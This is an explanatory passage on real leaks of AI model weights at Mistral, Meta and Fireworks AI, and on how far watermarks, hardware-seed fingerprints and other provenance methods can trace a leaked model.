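In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers themselves leaked the models, so they knew whom the marks should identify. Only a few real leaks have become public, and three of them happened in quite different ways. An employee of a Mistral customer posted a Mistral model, somebody shared weights that Meta had given to approved researchers, and intruders accessed customers' models at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others.

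### Mistral's watermarked model

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. The same day, an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link to it on the message board 4chan. According to VentureBeat, the model scored close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one test.

People suspected Mistral before the company said anything. The model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and "miqu" looked like short for "Mistral quantized". Some thought Mistral had leaked it on purpose, because the company liked to release models with little publicity.

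Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then explained on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model. Mistral had retrained Meta's Llama 2 to make the model and start working quickly with a few selected customers, who had copies. Mensch also said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", so the company may not have guarded it very closely.

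The leaked copy therefore had a mark, but Mensch didn't say what kind. It might have been a recipient fingerprint, or an ownership mark that every customer's copy shared. He also didn't say that Mistral had used the mark to find the employee, and neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that it did.

Mistral could have found the culprit without the watermark, although Mensch mentioned both in the same sentence. The employee might have confessed, the customer might have reported the leak, or Mistral might have asked its few early customers. If Mistral had sent a quantized version to only one customer, it would have known the source from the file format. If the customer had quantized the model, a mark in the weights would have had to survive quantization to identify the source, as several marks have in experiments.

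Within days somebody had also made an "unquantized" version, according to a machine learning scientist quoted in VentureBeat. Quantization discards information, so this can't have restored the original weights exactly, but it produced a second file with a different hash. A developer relying on a list of hashes might have recognised the first file but not the second.

Neither report names the customer or the employee, or explains how Mistral identified them. Mistral doesn't seem to have pursued the matter very hard. Mensch didn't ask for the model's removal, but joked in a comment that the person who posted it "might consider attribution". A company that had lost its best model would probably have investigated more thoroughly, and might have had to prove its case in court.

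### Meta's LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta decided whom to approve. In early March somebody shared the weights as a torrent, a way of distributing large files in which downloaders also pass pieces of the file to others.

The approved researchers and Meta's staff had copies, so the leak could have come from any of them or from someone who had broken into one of their computers. Meta doesn't seem to have publicly named a source or said whether the researchers' copies differed. It could have marked them without saying so, since announcing a mark encourages people to look for it, but there is no public sign that it did.

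The torrent would have been little help in finding the leaker, because once thousands of people are sharing a file, it's hard to tell who shared it first. If all the copies were identical, Meta's best evidence would have been its records of who had downloaded the weights before the torrent appeared.

Tracing the leak also became less urgent in July 2023, when Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted its licence. That release allowed Mistral to build a model on Llama 2.

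### Fireworks AI

Fireworks runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. It said in its first bulletin that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, according to David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*. On 9 November it announced that the damage was worse. For a limited set of accounts, the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to the company's post, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). (Secrets, in this case, are things like stored passwords and access keys.)

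"Incomplete" could mean that the intruders reached only parts of finished models, or that they reached models still in training. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) uses a Chinese word for "unfinished", which fits the second reading better.

A leaked copy with missing layers might still contain an identifier that the developer had repeated throughout the model, as Luan and colleagues do, but it could lack a mark placed in a single layer, like Brown and colleagues'. A model still in training might not have a mark yet.

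The intruders' second route was through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines. Criminals attacked the provider on 23 October, and the next day an intruder used it to reach those machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Fireworks said this affected more customer data.

Fireworks discovered the first break-in before any stolen model had surfaced, so nobody needed a mark to find the source. It hired investigators from the security firm Palo Alto Networks. None of the published accounts indicates whose models the intruders reached, how many models there were or whether anyone had marked them.

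But suppose a developer had given Fireworks a copy with its own recipient fingerprint, and that copy later appeared online. The fingerprint would correctly lead the developer to Fireworks, which was a victim. The fingerprint would be the same whether the thief had used stolen credentials, come in through the cloud provider or worked at Fireworks.

Access logs can also point to the victim instead of the attacker. Uber, one of the affected customers, says an attacker used Fireworks's valid credentials to read driver's licence data from a cloud environment Uber had built for Fireworks. David reports that Uber's alerts never went off. If somebody stole weights in the same way, the logs would show the victim's account opening files it had permission to open.

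The stolen weights may never turn up. Fireworks linked the activity to a criminal group that makes money by selling stolen access to language models, and such a group has little reason to give weights away. If the group ran a stolen model behind a paid service, the owner would need black-box reading to recognise the model.

Some of the models Fireworks runs aren't secret. The software company Notion, for example, used Fireworks for open-weight models. Anyone can download these, so a copy of one could have come from anywhere.

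Fireworks hasn't said how the intruders first got its credentials. It also hasn't ruled out finding more damage, according to 杨's summary of the November bulletin.

### How much three leaks can prove

The Mistral and Fireworks cases confirm that customers' employees and outside intruders can both get hold of weights, but they don't show how well marks work. Of the three companies, only Mistral is known to have mentioned a mark, and Mensch didn't say that it had identified anyone. None of the three cases has a public record like that of the Caridi case, in which investigators described the whole path from the watermark to the recipient.

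Even tracing three leaks out of three would prove little about a mark's reliability. A mark that worked only 37% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of tracing all three, since 0.37³ is about 0.05.

Publicised leaks are also unlikely to be typical, because people notice a good model on a public website but may never discover a stolen one that a competitor runs privately. AI developers may also be less eager than film studios to publicise the leaks they trace, since they might settle with the customer and keep their method secret.

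It's equally hard to tell whether marks deter people, because a leak that a mark prevented would leave nothing to report. Mistral's watermark didn't stop the employee, who may not have known about it.

### Traces that nobody planted

Weights can contain a lot of information about their past, even if nobody has marked them. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, who used to work at OpenAI, published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. DePue wanted to know whether Chinese companies were using NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which the US restricts for export to China. The evidence came entirely from weights that the companies had published.

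The method relies on how developers start a model:

1. Before training, software fills the weights with random-looking numbers. A single number, called the seed, determines what they are.
2. A graphics processor generates them on many cores at once. The number of cores affects which value ends up in which place. NVIDIA's older Hopper chips use 132 cores, and Blackwell chips use 148 or 152.
3. Some of the starting values survive even long training.
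4. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for those that reproduced the surviving values.

As a simplified example, suppose the cores take turns filling in one weight each. With 148 cores, the 140th weight gets the 140th core's first number. With 132 cores, the first round ends at the 132nd weight, so the 140th weight gets the eighth core's second number.

Anyone who tries 6 trillion combinations will find some accidental matches, just as a developer who tests every customer may find an innocent one that seems to match. DePue calculated that the best accidental match should be about eight standard deviations (8 sigma) above the average. For six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, each model's strongest match with Blackwell was between 49 and 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their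 hardware.

DePue then tried to recreate the starting values on real chips. Antipov (2026) reports in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* that a Blackwell B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of values from DeepSeek-V4-Flash almost perfectly, 445 of them identical to the last bit. A Hopper chip couldn't reproduce them.

The traces show only which chip generated the starting values. A developer could have generated them on one machine and trained the model on another. For five of the six models, DePue also couldn't completely rule out a specially configured AMD chip.

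The results for Moonshot's Kimi models are more relevant to tracing, because they also show how the models are related:

| Model | Released | What the starting values match |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Hopper |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Hopper |
| Kimi K2.7-Code | Six weeks before K3 | Hopper, apart from a small part that matches Blackwell |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Blackwell |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | November 2026 | Blackwell, with the same seed as K3 |

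DePue suggests that K3.1-Pro may be K3 with further training. If a developer found the same kind of match between its own model and a rival's, it would have good reason to suspect copying. It would still need other evidence, because developers often choose simple seeds such as 42, and two that used the same seed, software, chips and model layout could start from the same values by coincidence.

ZEN, a tool from the Georgia Institute of Technology, identifies which known model a customised one came from. The investigator takes a snapshot of a machine's memory while the machine runs the suspect model, which ordinary encryption can't prevent. Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Achieving Zen* that earlier methods could already recover weights from memory. ZEN also recovers the code that defines how the model works, and compares the weights and the code with a database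 of open-source models.

The researchers tested ZEN on 21 models, including Llama 3 and the image recognition model YOLOv10. According to Georgia Tech, it traced every customised model to the right original, even when the two differed by more than 83%. It also identified the changes and produced software patches that an investigator could use to rebuild a working copy. This could help a company prove that someone had broken its software licence. But the investigator needs access to the machine's memory, so ZEN can't trace a model behind a remote website unless the site's owner cooperates or a court intervenes.

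A third kind of trace comes from the order of the training data. Models tend to retain text better if it came late in training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, by Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, uses this tendency to test whether a suspect model, or a text it produced, comes from a particular developer's model. If the suspect model retains the developer's training texts better the later they came in the developer's random training order, it probably descends from the developer's model. The developer can test a suspect model by querying it, without having its weight file.

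Cisco (2026) looked for ancestry in both the weights and the behaviour of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. NVIDIA built some of these models from Alibaba's Qwen and others from Meta's Llama or from its own models. The researchers chose this family because public documents identify the ancestors, so they could check their methods against known answers.

None of these methods can tell identical copies apart. The seed, the hardware pattern and the order of the training data are all fixed before the developer makes copies for customers. If a thousand customers receive the same file, any calculation on it gives the same result for every customer.

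Differences can arise after delivery, though. If a hospital fine-tunes its copy on its medical notes and that version leaks, the leaked weights will contain changes that no other customer's copy has. Comparing them with the original weights would reveal those changes, and comparing them with the hospital's version could confirm where the changes came from. But if someone at the hospital had copied the file before it was fine-tuned, the leaked weights would match those delivered to every other customer.
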